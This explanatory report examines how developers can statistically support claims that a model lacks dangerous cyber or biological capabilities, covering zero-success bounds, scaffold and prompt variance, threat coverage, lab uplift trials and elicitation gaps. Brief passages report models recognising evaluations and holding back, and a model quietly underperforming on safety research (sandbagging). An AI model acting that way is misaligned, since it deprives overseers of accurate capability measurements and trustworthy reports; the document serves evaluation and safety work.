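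This analysis complicates the idea that one success counts for more than many failures. With 520 prompts and harm rates of 1 percent and 0.5 percent, Kaur finds that a clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single harmful output, because a complete absence of harm is surprising when harm should be fairly common. However, that comparison is about how often a model does something. On whether the model can do it at all, Kaur agrees that a reproducible success is strong evidence and that failures under a rare-event test provide almost none.

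Evaluators can get more evidence without adding more tasks. Kaur imagines a red-team campaign that would succeed against a dangerous model 90 percent of the time and against a safe one 10 percent of the time. If the campaign fails once, the odds that the model is dangerous fall ninefold. A benchmark on which the two models would succeed 0.1 percent and 0.05 percent of the time would need about 4,400 prompts without a success to match that. These rates are illustrative, and an evaluator would have to estimate the campaign's sensitivity, here 90 percent, separately. But the example is a good argument for putting effort into a few demanding attempts instead of thousands of routine ones.

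### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

In the hypothetical test, the 1.0 percent bound applies to the 60 tasks themselves, and the 4.9 percent bound applies to the wider class they came from. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in February as AI 800-3, names these two targets. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of questions in a benchmark, and generalized accuracy is performance on all potential questions similar to them. The two estimates may be nearly equal, but generalized accuracy needs a wider interval because the evaluator might have drawn different questions.

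Many evaluators publish one score without saying whether it measures accuracy on the tested tasks or generalized accuracy. The difference matters a lot for an absence claim, because attackers aren't restricted to the developer's 60 tasks. Even the middle reading of the claim therefore requires generalized accuracy.

Keller and colleagues estimate it with generalized linear mixed models. In the simplest such model, the log-odds of a correct answer equal the AI system's ability minus the question's difficulty. The model treats the difficulties as random draws from a distribution, whose spread it estimates from the answers of many systems at once. The evaluator can then work out how a system would do on new questions drawn from the same distribution.

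The team tried this on 22 leading language models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, the mixed models gave estimates of generalized accuracy similar to those from simple averaging, but with narrower intervals. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, some pairs of language models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. So one language model can be better on the benchmark's questions without good evidence that it is better on questions of that kind in general.

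On GPQA-Diamond, the question writers' difficulty ratings were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for language models. If the same is true of cyber tasks, a developer can't assume that a model that fails the tasks labelled "easy" will also fail those labelled "hard".

NIST also separates differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. A set of language models averaged roughly 83 percent on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about small tables and the other about whether arguments are logically valid. The models tended to get each table problem either consistently right or consistently wrong, but they were less consistent on the logic problems. Extra attempts are more informative in tests like the logic task, because a failure there may only be bad luck.

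Mixed models still can't give a usable estimate of a system's ability from a test with no successes, though. If a system fails every question, the ability that best fits its results is minus infinity, so the developer would still need an upper bound or a prior for that system. The developer could learn from other systems' results how widely the difficulties vary and which tasks go together. The method also needs more assumptions than simple averaging. Evaluators can check some of them, but 60 failures out of 60 provide little data for doing so.

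### Prompts and scaffolds are samples too

So far only the tasks have varied, but the developer also chose a prompt and a scaffold, and could reasonably have chosen others. Generalizability theory handles several such choices at once. It was originally used in educational testing to assess whether a pupil's mark would have been similar with other questions and other examiners. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) gives a tutorial on using it with language models.

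The evaluator tests several systems under every combination of tasks, prompts and scaffolds, and estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from each source. Leaving out the terms for combinations of sources and for repeated runs, the error in a system's average score is

error variance = V(tasks)/n(tasks) + V(prompts)/n(prompts) + V(scaffolds)/n(scaffolds)

Each V is the variance that one source contributes, and each n is the number of tasks, prompts or scaffolds that the evaluator sampled. The omitted terms are also variances, each divided by the product of the relevant n's.

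This error has two versions. The smaller one is for ranking systems, and it leaves out the effect of a scaffold that lowers every system's score equally, because that effect doesn't change the ranking. The larger one is for comparing a score with a fixed cut-off, and it includes that effect. A claim that a model lacks a capability compares the model with a capability threshold, so it needs the larger version.

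Adding tasks can't shrink the error due to scaffolds, because V(scaffolds) isn't divided by n(tasks). Suppose that V is 0.12 for tasks, 0.001 for prompts and 0.004 for scaffolds, and that the evaluator uses one prompt, one scaffold and 60 tasks. The error variance is 0.002 + 0.001 + 0.004 = 0.007, so the standard error is 8.4 percentage points. With 600 tasks it would be 7.2 points, and with infinitely many it would be 7.1. If the evaluator instead ran the same 60 tasks with four scaffolds, the standard error would be 6.3 points, and this would take 240 runs rather than 600.

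If a scaffold cuts off a security tool's output after 100 lines, it does so on every task, so the resulting failures don't average out. An evaluator who used only one scaffold can't estimate V(scaffolds), having no other scaffold to compare it with, but leaving the term out of the error bar amounts to setting it to zero.

The theory also provides a summary number, the generalizability coefficient, which is the variance due to real differences between systems divided by the sum of that variance and the error variance. A coefficient of 1 means the scores would rank the systems the same way under any equally acceptable conditions, and 0 means the ranking is pure noise.

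Kishore shows how repeated runs can mislead, using artificial data in which three language models grade 120 pieces of writing with four wordings of the instructions. When a grader repeated its grading with the same wording, its marks agreed closely, with reliabilities of 0.91 to 0.94. But the coefficient for a single grader and wording was only 0.74, because other graders and wordings would have ranked the writing differently. Running the same combination five times raised the coefficient to 0.78, while four runs spread over two graders and two wordings raised it to 0.88. A developer who makes five attempts per task with one prompt and one scaffold is using the least efficient of these designs.

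The theory has two weaknesses for absence claims. First, it describes a system's average score over the scaffolds that someone might use, but an attacker will look for the best one. If one scaffold in ten makes the model dangerous, the average is the wrong thing to bound. Second, like the standard error, the theory breaks down when every score is zero, because all the estimated variances are then zero too. An evaluator would then need easier tasks, or scores for partial progress, to learn how much scaffolds matter.

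### A large experiment with few models

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, ran the kind of experiment that the theory requires. Six models from six developers answered questions from four benchmarks, which covered social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and knowing when to refuse. Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds. In one, it worked in a loop with simple tools. In another, a second copy of the model criticised its answer. The third, map-reduce, split the question into parts, sent them to separate calls of the model and combined the answers. The experiment produced 60,112 scored answers. The benchmarks measure behaviour rather than dangerous capabilities, so the numbers don't carry over to cyber tests, but capability evaluators could copy the design.

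The effects of scaffolds were mostly small on average but large for some models on some benchmarks. The choice of scaffold explained 0.5 percent of the variation in scores, while the choice of benchmark explained 15.1 percent. Map-reduce lowered the overall score by 7.3 percentage points, and the other two scaffolds each lowered it by less than one. But DeepSeek V3.2's score on the truthfulness questions varied by 47.5 points depending on the scaffold. On the questions about pleasing the user, map-reduce lowered the score of Claude Opus 4.6 by 16.8 points and raised that of Llama 4 by 18.8. An evaluator therefore can't use the effect of a scaffold on one model to correct the score of another.

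Much of the map-reduce effect probably came from a fault in the scaffold. Most of the questions were multiple-choice, and when the scaffold split up a question, it usually dropped the answer options, so the separate calls were answering a different question. Testing ten times as many questions would not have fixed this, because they would have gone through the same step.

Gringras then calculated a generalizability coefficient for a single overall safety score and got 0.251, with a 95 percent interval from 0.000 to 0.879. The overall score might therefore be useless for telling the models apart, or it might be very good. Other defensible analyses gave very different estimates. The coefficient was 0.58 with one benchmark dropped, 0.37 with a different fitting method, and 0.00 with the data before exclusions.

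The analysis used 60,112 answers, but the number of answers has little effect on the precision of this calculation. One model had no usable data on one benchmark, so the analysis compared five models under four configurations on four benchmarks, and a variance estimated from four or five cases is very imprecise. Kishore's artificial data have the same problem. The estimated variance in severity between three graders was 0.077, with an interval from 0.020 to 4.136. Gringras projects that eight scaffolds and 12 benchmarks would raise the coefficient to 0.51, which is still low, and this projection is subject to all the uncertainty of the original estimate.

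About 59 percent of the random variance, by far the largest component, came from models doing relatively well on some benchmarks and badly on others, so the result doesn't show that scaffolds make evaluation hopeless. It does suggest that a developer who tries three or four scaffolds will learn whether they matter for its model, but not how much the next one might change the result.

### The ceiling on what more items can achieve

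Anand's study puts numbers on the point that some errors don't shrink with more tasks. Its subject is the practice of using one language model as a judge to grade the output of others. Anand collected 350,000 judgments in which nine judges scored the answers of several dozen systems from 0 to 5, on items from three public benchmarks and one purpose-built set. Some judges favour particular systems, and this favouritism is the same however many items they grade. With one judge and an unlimited number of items, the generalizability coefficient therefore approaches a ceiling:

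ceiling = V(systems) / (V(systems) + V(systems × judges))

V(systems × judges) is the variance due to judges disagreeing about which systems are better. On MT-Bench, a benchmark of conversation tasks, reliability with one judge could not exceed 0.600 however many items were used, and the conventional standard for adequate reliability is 0.8. Reaching 0.8 with 30 items would have taken 25 judges.

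The ceiling depends on which judges the evaluator would accept. The nine included a deliberately weak one and an outdated one. With only the six current models, the ceiling rose to 0.798 for MT-Bench and to between 0.829 and 0.929 for the other three sets. Anand concludes that a reliability figure has no definite meaning unless the evaluator states the full set of judges it is meant to cover. Likewise, "reliable across scaffolds" could mean across three variants of the developer's own software or across everything that attackers might build.

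Changing the procedure raised the ceiling more than adding items or judges did. When the judges only had to say which of two answers was better, they hardly disagreed about the systems, and the ceiling rose to 0.986. This estimate is based on only 11 systems, but even the lower end of its interval, 0.934, is above every ceiling Anand found for scores from 0 to 5. But comparison introduced a new bias. A system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, so evaluators have to run each comparison in both orders.

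The MT-Bench figures don't apply directly to a cyber test that checks automatically for a hidden string, because such a test has no judge. Their general lesson does apply when a language model grades partial progress towards an exploit. The algebra is the same for anything the evaluator holds constant. If the developer uses only one scaffold, the scaffold takes the judge's place in the formula, and adding tasks makes the results a more precise measurement of the model inside that scaffold.

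### The population behind the sample

All these methods assume that the tested conditions are a sample from the population of interest. Miller describes the population of questions as hypothetical and unseen. NIST's generalized accuracy refers to questions "similar to" those in the benchmark. Generalizability theory makes the choice of population more explicit, because the analyst must declare each source of variation either random, meaning the tested cases stand for others, or fixed, meaning the claim covers only those cases. In Kishore's example, declaring the three graders fixed raises the coefficient from 0.93 to 0.98 without any new data. The score looks more reliable because the claim no longer extends to other graders.

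Kaur distinguishes three requirements for generalising from a test: the sample must be large enough, the inputs must represent those in real use, and passing must reflect something more general than having learned to handle the particular test items. The formulas for zero successes cover only sample size.

Evaluators of dangerous capabilities rarely have a list of all relevant tasks to sample from at random, and nobody has a list of all scaffolds. Evaluators write tasks, adapt existing ones or pick those that earlier models failed, as OpenAI did for its 63 hard challenges. If the developer's engineers wrote the 60 tasks in the hypothetical test, the 4.9 percent bound applies to tasks those engineers would write, and adding more of them wouldn't extend the bound to an attacker's tasks.

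## When the tested tasks do not represent the threat scenarios

The 4.9 percent bound for the hypothetical test may not apply to real attacks, because the developer's 60 tasks are not a random sample of what attackers do. Evaluators have practical reasons to choose tasks that differ from real attacks.

### How evaluators choose tasks

A test has to be safe to run. The Virology Capabilities Test, for example, asks about laboratory methods and troubleshooting but leaves out explicitly hazardous material. For this reason, *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which gives a new model's results on the text-only questions, treats the test as a measure of risk-relevant knowledge, not of the ability to carry out biological misuse from start to finish.

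Evaluators also want tasks that are easy to grade. The tasks in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* are self-contained and well specified, and software can check whether the model has succeeded. This makes the tasks fair to both the AI agents and the people METR compares them with, but most real work draws on earlier conversations and familiarity with an existing code base. The benchmark in *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks*, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, covers three of the many steps involved. SecureBio chose steps that were technically demanding and measurable.

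Short tasks are cheaper to repeat, but a real intrusion into a company's network can go on for weeks. In May 2026, METR warned that, with the tasks it then had, its measurements were unreliable for work that would take a human more than 16 hours. Evaluators can also only write tasks for attacks they have thought of.

Adding more self-contained puzzles to a test suite does not test whether a model can carry out a long campaign against a defended network. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) distinguishes statistical imprecision, which shrinks as a sample grows, from identification problems, which only better data can reduce, however large the sample. Manski retells the joke about the drunk who looks for his keys under a street lamp because the light is better there. Developers make the same mistake when they build a test suite from whatever is easy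 to grade.

### A bound for the untested share

Manski's simplest example is a random sample in which some outcomes are missing, as when some people don't answer a survey. An analyst can calculate the average among people who answered and the share who didn't, but can't tell from the data what the others would have said. Without further assumptions, the analyst has to let the missing answers take every possible value. This gives a range for the population average, and for a yes-or-no question the range is exactly as wide as the share of people who didn't answer. Economists call this partial identification, because the data narrow the possible values without determining a single one.

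Untested threat scenarios are like the people who didn't answer. Let c be coverage, the share of the relevant threat scenarios, by weight, that the tested tasks stand for. Then

overall success rate = c × (success rate in covered scenarios) + (1 − c) × (success rate in uncovered scenarios)

The test gives an upper bound, u, for the covered scenarios. For the uncovered ones, the evaluator has to put in m, the highest success rate that they are willing to allow there:

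upper bound = c × u + (1 − c) × m

Suppose the 60 tasks represent 70 percent of the threat. If the developer assumes nothing about the other 30 percent, m is 1 and the bound is 0.7 × 4.9% + 0.3 × 100%, or about 33 percent. If the developer can defend the claim that the model would succeed at most 20 percent of the time in the untested scenarios, the bound falls to about 9 percent.

| Assumption about the untested 30% | Bound with 60 failed tasks | Bound with 600 failed tasks |
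| --- | --- | --- |
| The 4.9% or 0.5% bound applies there too | 4.9% | 0.5% |
| Success rate of at most 20% | 9% | 6% |
| None | 33% | 30% |

Testing ten times as many tasks makes a big difference only under the assumption in the top row. That assumption resembles the common one that survey answers are "missing at random", meaning that whether an answer is missing is unrelated to what it would have been. Manski thinks this is rarely credible outside an ideal randomised experiment. The top-row assumption is also hard to defend, since evaluators leave scenarios out for being long, dangerous or hard to grade. A developer who quotes 4.9 percent for the threat as a whole makes this assumption, usually without saying so.

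*Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020), a review of the field, uses the term "worst-case bounds" for ranges that rest on no assumptions beyond the data. The 33 percent figure doesn't quite meet that definition, because it depends on the assumption that coverage is 70 percent.

Some statisticians have found such bounds too wide to be worth reporting. William Cochran helped propose a worst-case analysis of surveys in the 1950s but later played it down because the values it gave were too large to be useful. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), a textbook, also describes the results as often very conservative. A bound of 33 percent would be a poor basis for deciding whether to release a model, but knowing that 30 of the 33 points come from untested scenarios would help the developer decide what to work on next.

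Manski answers the critics with what he calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility, under which stronger assumptions make an inference less credible. He recommends starting with no assumptions and adding them one at a time, so that readers can see what each one contributes. The 20 percent cap is an intermediate assumption, and it needs evidence. The 60 failures don't provide that evidence, because a model can consistently fail one task and reliably complete another of similar length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that an agent based on GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and was inconsistent on the rest.

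Getting the evidence may not take many tasks, though. If the developer could write 14 tasks that fairly represented the neglected scenarios, and the model failed them all, the 95 percent upper bound for those scenarios would be 19 percent. The combined figure would then depend on two bounds, each of which could be wrong, so confidence in it would be somewhat lower. The tasks might be expensive to run and need human graders, which is probably why nobody included them, but 14 of them would lower the overall bound more than 540 extra puzzles would.

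The formula bounds the average success rate across scenarios, which can understate the risk because attackers choose what to attempt. Suppose the model always succeeds in one untested scenario that carries 5 percent of the weight, and always fails elsewhere. The average success rate is 5 percent. But once attackers discover which scenario works, many will switch to it, and the weights will no longer describe what they do. A developer should therefore also report the highest success rate it can't rule out for any single serious scenario, which is 100 percent if any such scenario is untested.

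### Where a coverage figure could come from

The 70 percent in this example is invented, and real developers would have to estimate their own figure. They could ask experts to list scenarios and weight them, or collect records of past attacks and count how many used methods that the tests include.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, shows what the expert route involves. It concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and "uplift" means how much more a person can do with a model than with public tools alone. Under the framework, evaluators specify in advance who the attacker is, which steps an attack consists of and how much harm counts. In their own study, Gupta and colleagues considered only attacks meant to cause at least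 100 casualties. They tested people with a little relevant education, but not complete beginners or people with more skill. They assigned participants the weapon type and target, and excluded some later steps such as the attacker's escape.

These choices are reasonable, and the team states them openly. But each one excludes something that a broad claim of absence would cover, and such exclusions can change the conclusion. Model access produced a confirmed, material improvement in attack plans only in the radiological domain. If the team had left out that domain and weighted all four equally, it could have reported 75 percent coverage and no confirmed uplift.

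The weights are at least as open to dispute as the list of scenarios. Suppose experts list ten scenarios and the 60 tasks cover seven of them, so coverage is 70 percent with equal weights. If each of the three untested scenarios would do three times as much damage as each tested one, weighting by damage lowers coverage to 44 percent and raises the bound with no assumptions from 33 to 58 percent. Neither weighting is wrong, because equal weights might suit a claim about how often attacks would succeed, while damage weights suit a claim about expected harm.

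Both calculations treat the list as complete. If scenarios that nobody listed make up another tenth of the threat, the original 70 percent becomes 63 percent and the bound becomes 40 percent. The bound also depends on how the tasks are spread over the covered scenarios. If 50 of the 60 tasks are about web applications, the test provides little evidence about the other six covered scenarios, and the 4.9 percent bound shouldn't be applied to all seven.

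A task also counts towards coverage only if it is a valid proxy for the threat scenario. For example, a model's failure to exploit a server doesn't cover a scenario where the attacker has a stolen password for that server.

A single coverage number deserves some suspicion because the developer usually draws up the list of scenarios and benefits from a high figure. It would be better to publish the scenarios and weights and show the bound for several plausible values of coverage. If experts' estimates of coverage range from 50 to 80 percent, the bound with no assumptions ranges from 52 to 24 percent, which is too wide to be much help. With the 20 percent cap, it ranges from 12 to 8 percent. A developer who can establish the cap therefore doesn't need to estimate coverage very precisely.

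### Scenarios that nobody listed

Ecologists have a similar problem when they survey a forest and want to know how many species they missed. Statisticians have developed two measures for it. The missing mass is the total probability of everything not yet seen. The maximum unseen probability is the probability of the most common thing not yet seen.

The standard estimate of the missing mass, called the Good-Turing estimate, is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the sample size. If a developer collects 200 past cyberattacks, sorts them by main method and finds 12 methods that occur only once, about 6 percent of attacks probably use a method that isn't in the collection. That 6 percent could come from one fairly common method or dozens of very rare ones. The difference matters because the developer could find and test a single overlooked method used in 6 percent of attacks.

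Colombi, Beraha and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design*, study the maximum unseen probability. In their setting, each observation can contain several categories, as an attack can use several techniques. When there is a known list of M categories, a simple upper bound at confidence 1 − α is

maximum unseen probability ≤ log(M/α) / n

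where log is the natural logarithm and n is the number of observations. With 50 known techniques, 200 attacks and 95 percent confidence, it is 3.5 percent. So any listed technique that didn't occur in the 200 attacks probably occurs in fewer than 3.5 percent of attacks generally. For a single technique picked in advance, the rule of three would give 1.5 percent. The bound for the whole list is higher because, with 50 techniques, there are more chances that a fairly common one happened not to occur.

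Colombi and colleagues prove that when the list of categories is open-ended, no useful bound fixed before seeing the data can hold in every case. They still derive bounds from the pattern of what did occur, under a mild condition on how the probabilities add up. So statistics can sometimes put an upper limit on how common an unlisted category is.

But these results require independent observations and constant probabilities, and records of cyberattacks don't fit either requirement well. Victims don't detect every attack, governments keep some secret, and attackers copy each other. A capable AI model may also make some attacks practical that were previously too laborious, and historical records wouldn't include those.

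A developer could instead treat experts as the sample. If 20 experts independently list scenarios and none mentions a particular one, the developer can conclude with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 14 percent of such experts would mention it. This figure limits how often experts think of the scenario, but it does not measure how often attackers would use it. If the experts all trained in the same places and read the same reports, they may all have missed it for the same reason.

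Even with perfect sampling, these methods estimate only how much of the threat lies outside the list, which could help estimate the coverage figure c. They can't help estimate m, the model's success rate in the unlisted scenarios, or how much harm those scenarios would cause.

### Trials of novices in the laboratory

A more direct way to check a proxy is to have people attempt something closer to the real task. The best evidence comes from biology, because researchers there have run randomised trials.

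*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial in a physical laboratory. Language models had been outperforming experts on tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting, and the trial tested whether this translated into practical help. The team randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to use either the internet only (76 people) or the internet plus leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers (77 people). Participants worked alone on five tasks modelling a workflow for producing a virus from a genetic sequence, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The people assessing the results didn't know which group each participant was in.

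Three of the five tasks made up the core of the workflow. Four people with language models (5.2 percent) and five without (6.6 percent) completed all three. The clearest sign of a benefit was in growing cells, one of the core tasks, where 68.8 percent of the language-model group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the internet group. That difference was just short of statistical significance.

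Novices seem to do much better with AI when the work stays on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to language models raised novices' accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent across several benchmarks. On the Virology Capabilities Test, it raised their average score from 0.051 to 0.277. The two studies used different people and tasks, so this isn't a controlled comparison. Still, someone who had seen only the benchmark results would probably have expected a larger effect in the laboratory. Hong and colleagues also expected a larger effect, and had planned for success rates of 40.4 percent with language models and 18.8 percent without.

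This doesn't show that language models don't help novices in the laboratory, because so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all the tasks and estimated that language models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62. The language-model group also got further through the procedures, with higher completion on 21 of the 22 steps that the team tracked. To claim that the capability is absent, a developer would have to argue that uplift at the top of the range, 2.62 times, is acceptable.

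The trial is also a proxy for a real attempt, which would be harder because people would have to obtain materials and set up a laboratory. But participants had only eight weeks to complete the tasks and four hours of training in using language models, and 40 percent of the language-model group never uploaded an image. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result to estimate worst-case risk.

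The November 2026 reanalysis *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason for caution. Some people had taken the original result as evidence that hands-on skill was the main barrier. The reanalysis used participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. One task began with choosing the right materials and method, which participants could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the language-model group as having asked for the right materials, and only 12 of them (21 percent) went on to succeed. But many had also asked for wrong materials. According to the notebooks, only 29 used an approach that could have worked, which puts the success rate at 12 out of 29 (41 percent).

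The models had often given bad advice at this stage. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with poorly written questions. People who made a good choice may also have been better at laboratory work, so 41 percent could be too high for the group as a whole. Even so, the disappointing 2025 result seems to have been partly due to the 2025 models, so a developer can't rely on it for a model released in late 2026.

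This kind of delay is hard to avoid in trials with people. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) found that the median randomised trial in medicine tested a model released 21 months earlier, compared with three months for the median preprint. Trials are more realistic than benchmarks, but they may represent an out-of-date threat.

### Clean tasks and messy work

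METR's evidence from software is similar. Its original study found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and later work found that their performance drops substantially when they are scored holistically instead of by an algorithm. For example, recent agents wrote fixes that passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, but the software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of them, according to a March 2026 entry in METR's *Notes*.

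The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found a comparable gap in biology. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares models with PhD-level biologists on more than 280 open-ended questions about experiments, techniques and general knowledge. The experts scored 38 percent, and the best model scored about 60 percent higher, or roughly 61 percent. But when AISI gave models tools and asked them to design plasmids, small circular pieces of DNA used in genetic engineering, they could retrieve the components but struggled to complete a design from start to finish. SecureBio's benchmark results were similar. Models matched or beat PhD biologists on well-documented technical steps, had mixed results where the work required creativity, and could not automate the whole process.

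A test of single steps can make a model look more capable than it is at the whole job, partly because the chance of an error grows with the number of steps. A model that gets each of ten steps right 90 percent of the time will get all ten right only 35 percent of the time, if the steps are independent and it can't correct its errors.

A test of the whole job can also mislead in the opposite direction, by underestimating what a model and a person could do together. If someone with some training checks each step and has the model fix its mistakes, errors no longer accumulate in the same way. AISI found that non-experts using leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol compared with non-experts who had only the internet (interval 2.8 to 7.9). These were written plans, so the laboratory trial is a reason not to make too much of them. But AISI also reports that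 in its internal studies novices have succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues found no such relationship for the cell-growing task. AISI hasn't published enough detail to explain the difference, and people who use a model more may simply be more determined.

### When an unrealistic test is a cautious one

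Most of the direct comparisons above suggest that artificial tests make models look more useful than they are. A developer could therefore argue that unrealistic tests don't weaken a claim that a model lacks a capability, because a model that fails a clean, simplified version of an attack should certainly fail the messy real one.

This argument works when the test is an easier version of the same task. Suppose the developer gives the model a copy of the target with its defences switched off, supplies the source code and points out where the flaw is. A model that still can't write the exploit is very unlikely to manage it with the defences on and no hints, because the real attack includes every obstacle in the test and the attacker has no help that the model lacked. The success rate in the real scenario should be no higher than in the test, so the upper bound from the test also holds for the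 scenario.

Many tests don't meet these conditions, because they remove some difficulties and add others. A capture-the-flag puzzle has no defenders watching the network, which makes it easier than a real attack. But the model may have no internet access, a strict token limit and only one permitted way in, whereas a real attacker could look for a different target or ask a colleague. If the model failed because of these restrictions, its failure doesn't show that it would fail in a real attack, even if the puzzle was easier in other ways.

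The evidence that benchmarks overstate ability comes mostly from tests that models did well on. It shows that passing a proxy doesn't guarantee success at the real task. A claim that a model lacks a capability needs failure at the proxy to imply failure at the real task, which doesn't follow from that evidence. Maintainers may find half of the benchmark fixes that passed automatic tests unacceptable, but we can't infer from this how many of the rejected fixes would have been useful to somebody.

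Holistic scoring can also misrepresent a threat scenario, because software maintainers care about whether code is readable and fits the rest of the project, while an attacker usually only needs an exploit to work, perhaps once. The automatic check may therefore be closer to what a cyber attacker wants than the maintainer's judgement is, so a developer shouldn't lower its estimate of cyber risk merely because agents write untidy code.

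Unrealistic tasks can also change how a model behaves. A November 2026 entry in METR's *Notes* describes investigator agents exploring 19 alignment and 36 capability evaluations. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because an environment looked fake or a task looked like a trap. If a model holds back when a cyber task looks like a test, a more realistic task could produce a higher score even though it is harder.

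A developer can check part of this by running a more capable model on the same tasks. OpenAI's Astra has built a working chain of exploits against a hardened browser. If Astra failed many of the 60 tasks under the same conditions, that would show that a model can carry out a serious attack without being able to solve them, and the weaker model's 60 failures would be poor evidence of safety. If Astra solved nearly all of them, the tasks would pass this check, but only for the kind of attack Astra is known to be capable of.

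## How much better elicitation raises measured capability

A model can score below its true ability even on a well-chosen task. It may run out of tokens, lack a tool it needs or refuse the task. The elicitation gap is the difference between the model's measured score and the score it would get with better elicitation. Measured gaps range from almost nothing to more than 40 percentage points.

### Six causes of a misleading failure

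A small token budget is the simplest reason a test understates a model's capability. AISI points out that a fixed budget cuts off longer tasks first, because they need more tokens. Evaluators can raise the budget until the score stops improving, but they also need a way to continue once the model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once, is full. A common method is to have the model summarise its earlier work.

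Running too few attempts can also understate a model's capability. A model that solves a task 30 percent of the time will usually fail a single attempt, but it has a 97 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten. Evaluators can run more attempts, or let the model submit again after a wrong answer. If the attacker in the threat scenario could check each result, any success should count.

Scaffolds can fail in mundane ways. *ReCreate* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes coding agents that often saved their work in a way that left the grader with an empty submission. Adding one check before submission could raise the pass rate by more than 2 percent. Evaluators can catch such faults by reading the records of failed runs, and they can test whether the scaffold's design matters by trying scaffolds that work differently.

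When a model refuses a task, evaluators can switch to a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has trained to comply with unsafe requests. When the model complies but has had little training on that kind of task, they can fine-tune it on similar ones. Fine-tuning also comes closest to what an attacker with the weights could do.

Finally, the model may put in too little effort. Many models have a setting for how long they reason before answering, and evaluators can turn it up or prompt the model not to give up early. These measures may not help if the model is deliberately underperforming. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research without saying so. Earlier research recommended fine-tuning to bring out abilities that models hide. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) finds that, for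 models that researchers had trained to hide an ability, altering the model's internal processing works as well as fine-tuning and takes fewer resources.

### AISI's study of token budgets

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), mostly at AISI, measured how larger inference budgets affect performance, using up to 12 models and seven benchmarks. Their main experiment ran six Anthropic and OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks covering software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. They added earlier AISI results from two cyber tests. Ten models attempted a set of 71 capture-the-flag tasks, and five attempted The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network.

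The main experiment used one simple ReAct scaffold, in which the model takes an action, sees the result and chooses the next action. Each run had a budget of 5 to 30 million tokens. Whenever the running text passed 130,000 tokens, the model replaced earlier steps with a summary. It could submit up to 999 answers per run, but the run ended if another model judged three or more submissions in a row equivalent. In half of the runs, the model learned whether each answer was right, and in the rest it received only an acknowledgement. Each model made five runs at every task in each feedback condition. A run on a pass-or-fail task succeeded if any submission was correct. The cyber tests followed a similar protocol with feedback, and allowed 50 million tokens per run on the capture-the-flag tasks and up to 100 million on The Last Ones.

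The table shows how much the average score rose from the usual published budget (or the top of its range) to the study's budget. The last column gives each gain on a common scale.

| Benchmark | Usual budget in tokens | Budget in the study | Gain in points | Approximate gain per tenfold increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
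| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 12 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software issues) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

TerminalBench shows little improvement in the gain column only because its usual budget was already close to the study's limit. On the common scale, its scores rise more than those on Humanity's Last Exam. SWE-Bench Pro scores level off by 16 million tokens, but a smaller budget would have missed a lot of the gain. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* reports that success rates on the two software benchmarks rose by about 25 percent between one million and ten million tokens.

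Models also varied widely around these averages, with a spread of about 11 points either way on FrontierMath and 10 on Humanity's Last Exam. The FrontierMath set had only 12 tasks. A developer shouldn't add 12 points to a score as a standard correction for a small budget.

Letting a model submit more than once raised scores on all five benchmarks, with gains ranging from 6 points on FrontierMath to 17 on Humanity's Last Exam. On Humanity's Last Exam, extra submissions added 25 points when the model was told whether its answers were right and 9 points when it wasn't. That feedback is unrealistic for exam questions, since nobody who needed the answer could give it, but it is more realistic for exploits, because an attacker can often see whether one worked.

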